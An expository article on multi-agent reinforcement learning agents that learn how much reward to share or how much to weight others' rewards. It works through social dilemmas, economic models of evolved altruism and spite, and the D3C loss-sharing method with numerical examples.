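# Agents that learn how much of their reward to share or how altruistic to be

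## Sharing reward in a social dilemma, and the free-rider problem

Some artificial agents learn how generous to be. These agents are computer programs that earn points in a shared environment, usually a simple game. As they learn to play, they also adjust what fraction of their points they give to others, or how much others' points count toward the total they are trained to increase. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains several such programs together, build these agents mainly for social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if none did. Generosity can get a group out of such a dilemma, but it can also reward free-riders, agents that benefit from others' cooperation without contributing to it.

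### Several learners in one environment

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and training changes the policy so that future rewards grow. Written out, agent i maximises

V_i = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r_i(t) ]

where r_i(t) is its reward at step t, the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over everything random in the game and in the policies. A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, is a standard algorithm for the job. One part of it, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from a given situation. The actor is the policy itself, and training shifts it toward actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. An A2C agent that learns only from its own reward is the usual selfish baseline.

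Put several learners together and each one's surroundings contain co-players, other agents that act and usually learn as well. The simplest way to train them is to let each treat the rest as part of the scenery. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call this reactive training. It works very well when one agent's gain is another's loss, they point out, and guarantees nothing otherwise. Part of the trouble is technical, since the scenery keeps changing as the others learn. The rest has to do with where learning stops. If agents of this kind settle on fixed choices at all, they have settled on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. For two players with rewards R₁ and R₂, the pair (a₁*, a₂*) is an equilibrium when

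R₁(a₁*, a₂*) ≥ R₁(a₁, a₂*) for every a₁, and R₂(a₁*, a₂*) ≥ R₂(a₁*, a₂) for every a₂.

Nothing in these inequalities requires the outcome to be good for anybody.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, with the agent's own listed first, come from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

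| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | -0.2, 1.2 |
| Agent defects | 1.2, -0.2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever its partner does, an agent gets 0.2 less by cooperating than by defecting, while the partner gets 1.2 more. Two agents that cooperate get 1 each and two that defect get 0 each, but mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

When a game is repeated, an agent that remembers the last round can answer cooperation with cooperation. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Kong and colleagues gave their agents a memory of one round and ran 100 rounds per episode, but selfish A2C agents still ended in mutual defection. This fits a remark in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) that memory allows equilibria that sustain cooperation,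 but constant defection remains an equilibrium too, and selfish learners may well converge to it. The paper strictly defines a social dilemma as a game in which no policies that maximise the sum of both players' rewards form an equilibrium. A partner can then always profit at the expense of an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

How much a group loses through selfishness has a standard measure, the price of anarchy. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, write it in terms of losses, f_i(x) being the loss of agent i when the agents play the strategies x:

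ρ = [ max over Nash equilibria x* of Σ_i f_i(x*) ] ÷ [ min over all x of Σ_i f_i(x) ]

This ratio, ρ, is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. A value of 1 means that selfishness does not increase the group's loss. The strict definition needs positive losses, so payoffs like those above must first be converted to losses. If each agent's loss is 2 minus its payoff, the pair loses 4 under mutual defection and 2 under mutual cooperation, so ρ is 2. If the payoffs are subtracted from 1.5 instead, ρ is 3, and if they are subtracted from 10, it is about 1.1. For games with rewards, we can therefore learn little from the size of the ratio beyond whether it exceeds 1. This problem doesn't arise when losses have a natural zero, as minutes spent commuting do.

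### Cleanup and Coins

In grid-world games, the dilemma extends over space and time. An agent has to learn a sequence of moves that amounts to cooperating, because there is no single "cooperate" action.

The Cleanup game comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents move around a grid, each seeing only the 15-by-15 window of squares around it. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river that waters their field, and they stop growing once waste covers 40% of the river. Every episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so an agent has to leave the field and clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning gives no reward. The agents can also penalize each other with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

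To check that Cleanup is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues took away some agents' ability to clean, gave the rest a small group reward so that they would clean, and compared average returns for different mixes of the two. A game qualifies if mutual cooperation earns more than mutual defection and at least one of two temptations is present: "greed", where exploiting cooperators earns more than joining them, or "fear", where defecting among defectors earns more than being the only cooperator. Cleanup met these conditions. (The prisoner's dilemma above has both temptations.) Selfish learners do badly in it. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 selfish agents, drawing five at a time to play. The average collective return settled at about -10, which means the agents collected almost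 no apples and incurred a few fines.

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced Coins, in which two agents move on a small grid where coins appear in two colours, one for each agent. Picking up any coin earns 1, and picking up a coin of the other agent's colour also costs that agent 2. Total reward is highest when each agent collects only its own colour. If both collect every coin they see, about half the coins go to the wrong agent and, as Kong and colleagues note, the expected scores add up to 0. Coins is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than Cleanup is, because the harm is immediate and falls on one known victim. In Cleanup, the benefit arrives later and goes to whichever agents are near the apples, so it is harder for a learner to connect the benefit with the agent that did the cleaning.

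The versions of these games differ between papers, so raw scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. Gemp and colleagues let coins appear at random over episodes of 500 steps, while Kong and colleagues keep exactly one coin on the board. Kong and colleagues also use Cleanup with four agents on an 8 by 8 map, without beams, so an agent has to walk to the waste to remove it.

### Giving and caring

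"Sharing reward" covers two different arrangements. An agent can give, passing a share w of its own reward or loss to another agent, which changes what the recipient is rewarded for. An agent can also care, which means its own objective puts a weight c on the other's reward. Caring transfers no reward and changes only the caring agent's motives.

The payoff table is enough to show how much these differ, assuming a single round, no motives besides those stated, and gifts that pass on losses as well as gains.

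If both agents give each other a share w of their payoffs, each receives (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times the partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 1.2(1 − w) − 0.2w, or 1.2 − 1.4w. Against a defector, cooperating yields −0.2 + 1.4w and defecting yields 0. In both cases, cooperating is better when w is above 0.2/1.4 = 1/7. Cooperation is then dominant, meaning best whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium and the price of anarchy falls to 1.

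If only agent A gives, B receives its own payoff plus w times A's. When A cooperates, B gets 1 + w by cooperating and 1.2 − 0.2w by defecting. When A defects, B gets −0.2 + 1.2w by cooperating and 0 by defecting. In both cases B does better by cooperating once w exceeds 1/6. A still gains by defecting, because it keeps the fraction 1 − w of whatever it earns, and shrinking all of its payoffs by the same factor doesn't change their order. At w = 0.2, A defects, earns 1.2, hands over 0.24 and keeps 0.96, while B cooperates and finishes with 0.04. The giver is therefore the one who exploits, since it gives B only slightly more than the 0.2 that B loses by cooperating.

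Caring reverses the roles. If A maximises its own payoff plus c times B's, it faces the same comparisons that B faced before, with c in place of w, and cooperates once c exceeds 1/6. B is selfish, so it defects and gets 1.2, while A gets −0.2.

| Arrangement | Cooperation needs | Who cooperates | Rewards at a share or weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give w | w > 1/7 | both | 1 and 1 |
| Only A gives w | w > 1/6 | B | A 0.96, B 0.04 |
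| Only A cares, weight c | c > 1/6 | A | A -0.2, B 1.2 |
| Both care, weight c | c > 1/6 | both | 1 and 1 |

The figure 1/6 is the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, 0.2/1.2. It drops to 1/7 when both agents give because each then has a smaller stake in its own payoff. More generally, if A gives away a share w_A of its reward and B gives away w_B, A cooperates when w_A + 6w_B > 1, so the share A receives counts six times as much toward cooperation as the share it gives.

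These thresholds apply only to this game. In Coins, counting only the pickup, a wrong coin is worth 1 − 2c to an agent that cares about the other's reward with weight c, so c has to exceed 1/2 before the agent leaves the coin alone. If both agents instead give away a share of their reward, that share has to exceed 1/3. Groups of more than two need a separate calculation.

If two agents each give a fraction w of their reward to the other, they maximise the same quantities as two agents that each weight their own payoff by 1 − w and their partner's by w. An experiment on such a pair therefore can't show whether the agents are giving reward away or valuing each other's payoffs. Distinguishing the two requires an agent that stays selfish.

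### Income or training signal

The case of the lone giver assumes that B's algorithm learns from the sum of B's own reward and the 0.24 it is given. Otherwise, the added reward doesn't change B's behaviour. This assumption is easy to miss in simulations, where reward is a number that a programmer feeds to a learning algorithm.

If the gift is real income, such as money or computing time that B's owner values as much as winnings from the game, any selfish learner will count it, because its only objective is to raise its income. The threshold of 1/6 then applies to unfamiliar co-players as well as familiar ones. But the gift may be only a training signal, where A announces its reward and B's update rule is designed to mix in part of it. The designer of a selfish learner can leave that step out, and B then learns only from the game's own rewards and defects whatever share A offers. This makes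 no practical difference among agents that one laboratory trains together, but it may determine whether giving achieves anything when agents meet co-players of unknown design.

Whether the gift counts as income also affects how to read a score. In the example with w = 0.2, B ends up with 0.04 if it does and −0.2 if it doesn't, so the same moves either benefit B slightly or exploit B.

If gifts count as income, sharing must satisfy budget balance, which means it moves reward between agents without creating or destroying any. The zero-sum gifting of Kong and colleagues does this by subtracting whatever an agent gives from its own reward. Gemp and colleagues also enforce budget balance, and they object that several earlier gifting schemes add reward from an unexplained source. The objection seems right, because if reward could come from nowhere, a bonus of 0.21 for every act of cooperation would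 remove the prisoner's dilemma, and agents would not need to learn to be generous. Budget balance does not apply to a caring weight, which transfers nothing. But a caring weight requires the agent to know what the other agent earns, and Kong and colleagues doubt that this is realistic in many settings.

### Designs with a fixed weight

Before agents adjusted their own generosity, designers set it for them. The prosocial agents of Peysakhovich and Lerer maximise

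U_i = (1 − α)·R_i + α·R_j

where α is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that counts both rewards equally. This is a caring weight of α/(1 − α), so in the prisoner's dilemma above such an agent cooperates once α passes 1/7. Peysakhovich and Lerer had a different game in mind. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting together, a lone hunter does badly, and foraging is safe; hunting together and foraging apart are both equilibria. They proved that in the two-player, two-action version a sufficiently high α in either agent steers the pair to the hunt. A single prosocial agent suffices there because the partner's best reply to a hunter is to hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, and they warn in their conclusion that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

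OpenAI Five, the system with which OpenAI beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, shared reward among its five players through a number called team spirit. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a player with raw reward ρ_i learned from

r_i = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·ρ̄

with ρ̄ the team's average (the ρ here has nothing to do with the price of anarchy). The developers wanted τ = 1 in the end, with every reward split equally. They started at 0.3 all the same, since a player that receives reward for a teammate's good move has trouble telling which of its own moves were good. Over the training run they raised τ by hand to 1.0. On the formula, a player kept 76% of what it earned at the start and 20% at the end. So the weight did change, but on the developers' timetable and without regard to how any teammate behaved. It had no need to: one developer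 trained all five, the five won or lost together, and no outsider was there to free-ride.

In psychology, social value orientation means a person's preference about how to divide resources between self and others. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward over the agent's own. They give each agent a target angle, and the agent loses utility in proportion to how far the actual angle is from it. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with 45° prefers equal rewards, and one with 90° is purely altruistic. In Cleanup, populations with every agent at 45° had an average collective return of only 1.1, compared with 564 with every agent at 90° and 1,939 for mixed populations averaging 75°. High targets therefore raised the group's return, but in populations where nearly every agent had one.

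In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained a selfish newcomer against agents that weighted others' reward differently. Each of these agents received its own reward times cos θ plus the others' average reward times sin θ, which is equivalent to giving the others' average a weight of tan θ relative to its own reward. They trained the agents at θ = −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, froze them, and then trained the newcomer to maximize its own reward against them. In a Stag Hunt, the newcomer tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect against everyone, because each frozen agent either always cooperated or always defected, and defecting earns more against both kinds.

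The free-rider problem also appears in Cleanup. Kong and colleagues put one agent that maximises the group's total reward among three selfish A2C learners. That agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while the other three ate the apples. The group as a whole still did far better than four selfish agents would have.

A fixed caring weight leaves an agent open to exploitation because its training doesn't discourage it from cooperating with a defector. With a weight of 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the exploited agent earns −0.2 and the defector earns 1.2, so the exploited agent's objective is −0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4. If it defected too, its objective would be 0. Further training therefore reinforces cooperation with the defector.

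The weight can vary with the outcome. Hughes and colleagues gave agents a form of guilt, a penalty equal to β times the amount by which they are ahead (averaged over co-players). In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator then yields 1.2 − 1.4β, so with β above 1/7 a guilty agent cooperates with cooperators. It still defects against defectors because an agent that is behind incurs no penalty. In Cleanup, however, this protection against exploitation was weak. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation required a whole group of them. Perhaps being ahead is too crude a sign of free-riding when the work and the apples are in different places.

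Adaptive designs try to do better by letting generosity respond to experience. D3C agents learn by trial how to mix their losses with those of others, and a LASE agent gives more to co-players whose actions raise its own expected reward. But withdrawing generosity is risky, even between agents that are both willing to share. Suppose A and B each give away 0.2 of their reward and cooperate, earning 1 each, and B then mistakenly cuts its gift to zero. By the rule w_A + 6w_B > 1, A no longer has enough reason to cooperate, while B still does because it receives A's gift. If gifts are income, A ends up with 0.96 and B with 0.04, so most of the loss falls on B, the agent that withdrew. If they were caring agents instead, B would stop cooperating and take 1.2 at A's expense, until A also withdrew and both were back at 0.

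Each design therefore raises two questions. Does it lead agents to stop being generous to free-riders? If so, do prosocial agents, those disposed to share or to care about others, still cooperate with each other?

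## When it pays an agent to care about others: models from economics

Economists studied adjustable generosity long before anyone trained agents on Cleanup. They mostly model caring rather than giving, and they let the caring weight c vary. In some models, c depends on what sort of partner the agent has met. In others, agents with different values of c compete, and the values whose holders earn the most become more common in the population.

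### Kindness that depends on the partner

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, looked for a single set of preferences that would explain how people play several laboratory games. Each person i has a fixed coefficient of altruism a_i between −1 and 1. It is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish person and negative for a spiteful one, who will pay to make someone else lose money. The weight that i puts on j's money depends on both coefficients:

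c_ij = (a_i + λ·a_j) / (1 + λ)

The number λ sets how much the other's kindness matters, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as i's own). People can't see each other's coefficients, so they infer them from moves in the game.

With λ at 0.45, the value Levine settled on, a person with a coefficient of 0.3 puts a weight of 0.30 on an equally kind partner, 0.165/1.45 (about 0.11) on a partner at −0.3, and −0.07 on one at −0.9. Cooperating in the previous section's one-round prisoner's dilemma takes a weight above 1/6, so if this person knows whom they are facing, they cooperate with the first partner and defect against the two spiteful ones. They also cooperate with a selfish partner, whose coefficient is 0, because the weight is 0.3/1.45, or about 0.21, even though that partner will defect. To cooperate with someone who has the same coefficient and still defect against a selfish partner, a person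 needs a coefficient between 0.17 and 0.24.

Levine estimated the numbers from two games. In the ultimatum game, one player demands part of $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. If both players are selfish, the first should demand at least $9.95 and the second should accept. Alvin Roth and colleagues had run this game in four countries, and in the tenth and last round nobody demanded more than $9. Levine sorted the 130 demands into three groups. About 28% were near $5, and all of these were accepted. Another 52% were near $6, with 82% accepted, and the remaining 20% were near $7 or higher, with 65% accepted. Levine matched the groups to three types of people: altruistic, normal and spiteful.

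These figures rule out λ = 0. For 65% of people to accept a $7 demand, the normal type has to be indifferent between accepting and refusing it, so 3 + 7c = 0, where c is the weight they put on the proposer's money. This gives c = −3/7. If λ were 0, normal people would put that same weight on everybody's money, including when they made demands themselves. Demanding $6 would then be worth 0.8 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = 3.43 to them and demanding $7 would be worth 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = 3.71, so they would demand $7, which they didn't do. With λ above 0, the weight also depends on the other person's type. Only spiteful people demand $7, so responders can infer the proposer's type from the demand, and a normal person with a mild coefficient of −0.22 puts a weight of −0.43 on the proposer's money. Any λ from about 0.22 to 0.58 fits the data, and Levine admits that the choice of 0.45 is somewhat arbitrary.

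The altruists' coefficient, c, comes from the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player can take 80% of a pot and leave the rest to the other, or pass, which doubles the pot. At the fourth and last move, taking gives the mover $3.20 and the other player $0.80, while passing gives them $1.60 and $6.40. In experiments by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, 18% of the players who got that far passed. Levine concluded that altruists must be indifferent between taking and passing, so 3.20 + 0.80c = 1.60 + 6.40c and c = 2/7, or about 0.29. This fixed the last number in the model, so the earlier moves could be used to test it. Players' departures from their best choices cost them about 1.5 cents per game on average if the best choices are those in Levine's model, compared with 14.5 cents if they are those of a selfish player.

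The formula gives these weights for the three types:

| | Toward an altruist | Toward a normal person | Toward a spiteful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist (28%, a = 0.29) | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal (52%, a = −0.22) | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful (20%, a = −0.90) | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, only pairs of altruists who recognise each other would cooperate, and these make up about 8% of random pairs. If altruists can't recognise each other, nobody cooperates, because an altruist puts a weight of only 0.13 on an average stranger.

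Levine also tried the estimates on a contribution game run by Mark Isaac and James Walker, in which each token contributed pays a return to every player in the group. Under the formula, the minimum coefficient for contributing is 1.22, 0.47, 0.26 and 0.15 in the four versions of the game. (Levine's printed figures are each about 0.09 lower, apparently because they leave out the term for the other players' average coefficient.) Altruists, whose coefficient is 0.29, should therefore contribute nothing in the first two versions and everything in the last two. Actual contributions were close to this prediction, at 0%, 7%, 29% and 24% of the maximum, but most contributors gave only some of their tokens, whereas the theory predicts that each player gives all or none.

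The model fails in the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give another. Under the model, nobody with a weight below 1 should give anything, but people do. The estimated amount of spite is also hard to believe. On these estimates, 72% of people have negative coefficients, and a normal person would pay up to 22 cents to make another normal person lose a dollar. Levine cites a one-round contribution game, run by John Van Huyck and colleagues, in which players could be spiteful but had nothing to retaliate against, and hardly any were spiteful. The evidence that people's generosity depends on how others treat them therefore seems stronger than the evidence for the exact coefficients.

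### A weight that partners can see

Levine left open why anyone should have such preferences. Alger (2022) notes in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that for decades economists took the preferences in a population as given. The indirect evolutionary approach instead explains them as the result of selection. Agents choose the actions that best satisfy their preferences, which can include concern for others, but those preferences spread or die out only according to the material payoff the actions bring, such as money or offspring.

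The contest ends at an evolutionarily stable preference. R(c′, c) is the material payoff of an agent with weight c′ whose partner has weight c. A weight c is stable if, for every other weight c′, either R(c, c) > R(c′, c), or the two are equal and R(c, c′) > R(c′, c′). A few newcomers with a different weight then can't spread.

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, applied this test to pairs of agents who choose amounts x and y and earn

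U₁ = x(ky + m − x) and U₂ = y(kx + m − y)

where m is positive and k lies between −1 and 1. If k is positive, each agent benefits when the other does more. Also, the more the partner does, the more it pays an agent to do, a relation that economists call strategic complementarity. Two people working on a joint product are an example. If k is negative, each agent's activity hurts the other and makes it less worthwhile for the other to be active. These are strategic substitutes, as when two firms flood the same market.

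Each agent maximises its own payoff plus its caring weight times the other's: V₁ = U₁ + c₁U₂ and V₂ = U₂ + c₂U₁. (Bester and Güth used weights that sum to 1, which comes to the same thing.) Both weights are visible. Agent 1's best x is the point where a small change in x no longer alters V₁:

m + ky − 2x + c₁ky = 0, so x = [m + k(1 + c₁)y] / 2

By the same reasoning, y = [m + k(1 + c₂)x] / 2.

Agent 1's weight doesn't appear in agent 2's rule. If c₁ changes, x changes, and agent 2 then adjusts y by k(1 + c₂)/2 for each unit of x. A weight that serves agent 1's material interest has to take this reply into account. It puts x where U₁ is highest once y has adjusted:

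m + ky − 2x + kx · k(1 + c₂)/2 = 0

The two conditions on x agree when c₁y = k(1 + c₂)x/2. In a population with a single weight c, both agents choose the same amount, so this reduces to c = k(1 + c)/2, and therefore

c = k / (2 − k)

For k = 0.5 the stable weight is 1/3. No other weight does as well against it, because U₁ has a single peak in x once y adjusts.

With m = 1 and k = 0.5, an agent's material payoffs for two possible weights are as follows.

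| | Partner's weight is 1/3 | Partner's weight is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's weight is 1/3 | 0.469 | 0.446 |
| Agent's weight is 0 | 0.465 | 0.444 |

When a selfish agent enters a population of carers, it earns 0.465 from meeting a carer, who earns 0.446. But carers mostly meet each other and earn 0.469, so the selfish newcomer can't spread. In a selfish population, a lone carer earns slightly more than the selfish agents earn from each other, because it does more and its partner responds by doing more too. The partner gains even more than the carer, but caring can still spread because the other selfish agents rarely meet a carer and so earn less.

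Two agents at the stable weight of 1/3 recover about 44% of the difference between selfish play and the best outcome, in which both have a weight of 1 and earn 0.5 each. A population with a weight of 1 would not last, because a newcomer with a weight of 0.45 would earn 0.521 in it. The stable weight can also harm people outside the pair. The same equations describe two firms that set prices for similar products, where a weight of 1/3 makes each firm raise its price from 0.67 to 0.75 out of regard for its competitor, and customers, whom the model leaves out, pay the higher price.

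For negative k, Bester and Güth found that selfishness is stable, but they allowed only weights from 0 to 1. As DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton recount in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Alex Possajennikov lifted that restriction in 2000 and showed that c = k/(2 − k) holds for negative k too. At k = −0.5 the stable weight is −0.2, which means the agent is spiteful. When its partner can see this, the agent does more and the partner does less. If all agents have this weight, each earns 0.156, less than the 0.160 that selfish agents would earn.

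The exact formula depends on these payoffs, but the distinction between complements and substitutes matters more generally. *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese commentary on the paper by 鵜野, gives the result for a broad class of symmetric two-player games. Among weights from 0 to 1, pure selfishness can be stable only with substitutes, and some altruism can be stable only with complements.

### Hidden weights and faked ones

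All of this depends on the partner seeing the agent's weight. Suppose a selfish newcomer joins a population with weight 1/3, and its partners can't tell, so they choose 0.75 as they do with each other. The newcomer's best reply is 0.6875, which gives it a payoff of 0.473, more than the 0.469 that the carers get with each other. In the derivation, hiding the weight removes the term for the partner's reply, and the condition becomes c = 0, because caring then only moves the agent's choice away from the one that maximizes its own payoff.

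Between these extremes, the weight shrinks smoothly. Suppose a partner learns the agent's weight with probability p and otherwise assumes the usual weight, and the agent acts without knowing whether the partner has learned it. The partner's reply is then p times as strong on average, so c = pk(1 + c)/2 and the stable weight is pk/(2 − pk). For k = 0.5, the stable weight is 0.33 when p = 1, 0.14 when p = 0.5, and 0.03 when p = 0.1.

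*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, lets evolution draw on any preferences, not just a fixed weight on the other's payoff. It shows that in games with a finite number of actions, if partners see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give both more. For example, a population that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma can be invaded by a few mutants who like to defect against defectors but prefer to cooperate with their own kind. The mutants get 0 from the incumbents, just as the incumbents do, but 1 from each other, so they spread. Economists call this the secret handshake. The efficiency requirement also counts against Bester and Güth's result, since agents at 1/3 earn 0.469 when 0.5 is possible.

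Dekel and colleagues found that when agents cannot see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The findings for visible and hidden preferences mostly hold when recognition is nearly perfect or nearly absent, though even a slight chance of recognizing another agent's preferences can destabilize an inefficient equilibrium.

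DiGiovanni and colleagues doubt that the handshake would work once complicated strategies take more resources to run. A mutant that imitates the incumbents and also recognises its own kind needs a more complicated strategy than an agent that always plays the same action. This argument seems convincing for mutants that arrive one at a time, but less so for mutants that arrive in groups. Rare mutants almost never meet each other, so even a small penalty for complexity would outweigh the benefit of recognising their own kind.

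DiGiovanni and colleagues object to the older models because agents could openly commit to an action instead of a preference. In the example above, an agent known to choose 0.75 whatever happens gets the same reply from a carer as another carer would, and earns the same 0.469, so caring is no longer the only stable strategy. In a single game, caring even loses if working out a best reply is penalized more than repeating a fixed action, and the population ends up playing the selfish equilibrium. But an agent that faces many different games needs a separate fixed action for each, while it can use one caring weight for all of them. In their numerical experiments, a large enough penalty on game-specific settings brought back both caring and spite.

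A more practical worry is that an agent could fake caring about others if partners treat caring agents better. But Robert Frank, whom 鵜野 cites, argued that people unintentionally reveal their preferences through their breathing, voice and facial muscles. 鵜野 adds that altruism should be most common among relatives and close friends, because they know each other well. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that agents often have reason to deceive, but point to theorems showing that players who update their beliefs rationally over repeated games can, under certain conditions, learn each other's preferences.

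Frank's reply doesn't carry over to software, and learning from behaviour has a weakness that is visible in Levine's account of the centipede game. A player who passes suggests that they are an altruist and so gets kinder treatment later. On Levine's estimates, even the spiteful 20% do better by passing at the first move, and hardly anyone took the money there, so an early pass is almost no evidence of who is kind. The types behave differently only later, when generosity costs more and fewer moves remain in which to benefit from it. Learning a partner's weight from its conduct probably works best when a less altruistic partner would lose reward by imitating some of that conduct.

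### An agent that tunes its own weight

The argument also works without evolution. In a 1994 model by Julio Rotemberg, selfish people first decide whether to become altruistic and then act on their chosen preferences. They choose altruism when their actions are complements. According to 鵜野, Bester and Güth preferred evolution because they found it hard to accept that a selfish person could decide to become a true altruist. This is less of an obstacle for a program, where the caring weight is a number that a second learning process can set. If that process adjusts the number based on the agent's own material reward, it should move toward the same weights as evolution, provided it can detect how the partner responds.

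This condition may be hard to meet. A learner that treats its co-players as a fixed part of its environment measures the effect of changing its weight while everyone else behaves as before. It will therefore lower its weight to zero, as it would if the weight were hidden, even when the others can see it. To find the benefit of caring, it has to keep a new weight long enough for its co-players to notice and adapt before it checks its score. Even then, the noise of training could easily hide the benefit, since a lone carer in a selfish population gains only about 0.4% when k = 0.5. A variant of D3C that adjusts sharing by each agent's own loss did fail, although D3C agents give away reward rather than care about others.

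In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains nothing from a fixed weight on its partner, even a visible one, because a selfish partner defects anyway. An agent can gain by being kind there only if its partner's weight responds to that kindness, as in Levine's formula, and the response has to be strong. Suppose B has a coefficient of 0.2, λ is 0.45, and both agents see each other's coefficients. If A sets its own coefficient to 0.12, B's weight on A is 0.175, just enough for B to cooperate. A's weight on B is 0.145, which isn't enough, so A defects and gets 1.2. Any coefficient from about 0.09 to 0.15 has this effect, and an agent that tunes its coefficient for its own gain would settle in that range.

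The gap disappears when λ is 1, because both agents then put the same weight on each other. Either both cooperate or neither does, so A does best by being kind enough that both cooperate. With a smaller λ, B is safe from this trick only if its coefficient is no higher than it needs to cooperate with agents like itself.

*Preference Evolution and Reciprocity*, by Sethi and Somanathan, goes beyond Levine's formula. Its agents put positive weight on the payoffs of sufficiently altruistic partners and negative weight on those of selfish ones, so they will accept a loss to make a selfish agent worse off. Such preferences can invade a selfish population in a class of games where payoffs depend on an agent's own action and the total of the group's actions. These agents lower everyone's payoffs while they are rare and raise them once they are common. Punishing free-riders could therefore seem like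 a mistake to a learning agent for some time before it increases the agent's reward.

Cleanup seems closer to the case of substitutes, at least once the river is clean enough for apples to grow. The more one agent cleans, the less another gains by joining in. If the two-player results carry over, an agent that tunes its weight on others' rewards to get more apples for itself should end up caring about no one else, and it would benefit from letting the others see that it won't clean.

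## How D3C agents learn to share their losses

D3C agents learn how generous to be while they learn to play, instead of using a weight that the designer fixed in advance. D3C is short for "decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise". Gemp and colleagues describe the method in terms of losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so an agent tries to keep its loss low. It can pass part of that loss to a co-player, which then has a reason to help reduce it.

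No central coordinator sets the shares. A coordinator would have to collect every agent's preferences, and collect them again whenever they changed. If it failed, the whole system would fail too.

### Who learns from whose losses

The shares of n agents form a matrix A with n rows and n columns. The entry A_ij is the fraction of agent i's loss that goes to agent j, and A_ii is the fraction that agent i keeps. Agent i controls row i, whose entries can't be negative and must add up to 1. But agent i learns from column i:

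f_i^A = A_1i·f_1 + A_2i·f_2 + … + A_ni·f_n

Here f_j is agent j's loss in the game, and f_i^A is agent i's training loss, which its learning algorithm tries to reduce.

As an example, suppose three agents lose 10, 20 and 30 in the game and have these shares. (The first column comes from Gemp and colleagues, and the other numbers are made up.)

| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
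| From agent 1 (loss 10) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| From agent 2 (loss 20) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| From agent 3 (loss 30) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Training loss | 30 | 19 | 11 |

Agent 1 did best in the game but has the highest training loss, mainly because agent 3 sends it half of its own loss of 30. If agent 3 kept 0.8 of its loss and sent 0.1 to each of the others, the training losses of agents 1, 2 and 3 would be 18, 16 and 26. Agent 3 can make this change alone, and the others can't refuse the loss it sends them.

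The training losses add up to 60 in both cases, as the game losses do. In the sum of the training losses, the weights on each f_j are the entries in row j, which add up to 1. Budget balance therefore holds whatever shares the agents learn. Because no entry can be negative, an agent can't come to want another's loss to rise, unlike Levine's spiteful people.

OpenAI's team spirit corresponds to a matrix of this kind in which a single number, chosen by the developers, determines every entry. In D3C, each agent can give a different weight to each co-player.

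### Why change the losses at all

One might instead try to make the agents better at predicting each other. Gemp and colleagues give a small game in which this wouldn't help. Two agents choose x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and their losses are

f₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ) and f₂ = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ)

With κ = 0.1, each agent does best by choosing 0 whatever the other does, so both lose 10. If both chose about 0.95, each would lose only 1.9. Algorithms such as LOLA, which let an agent consider how its moves will affect what the other learns, also end up at 0, because agent 1's choice doesn't change which x₂ is best for agent 2. Gemp and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the game rather than the learning.

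If each agent passes a fifth of its loss to the other, agent 1 minimises 0.8x₁² + 0.2/(x₁² + 0.1), plus terms it can't influence. Agent 1 then chooses x₁² = 0.4, agent 2 chooses x₂² = 0.4, and each loses 2.4.

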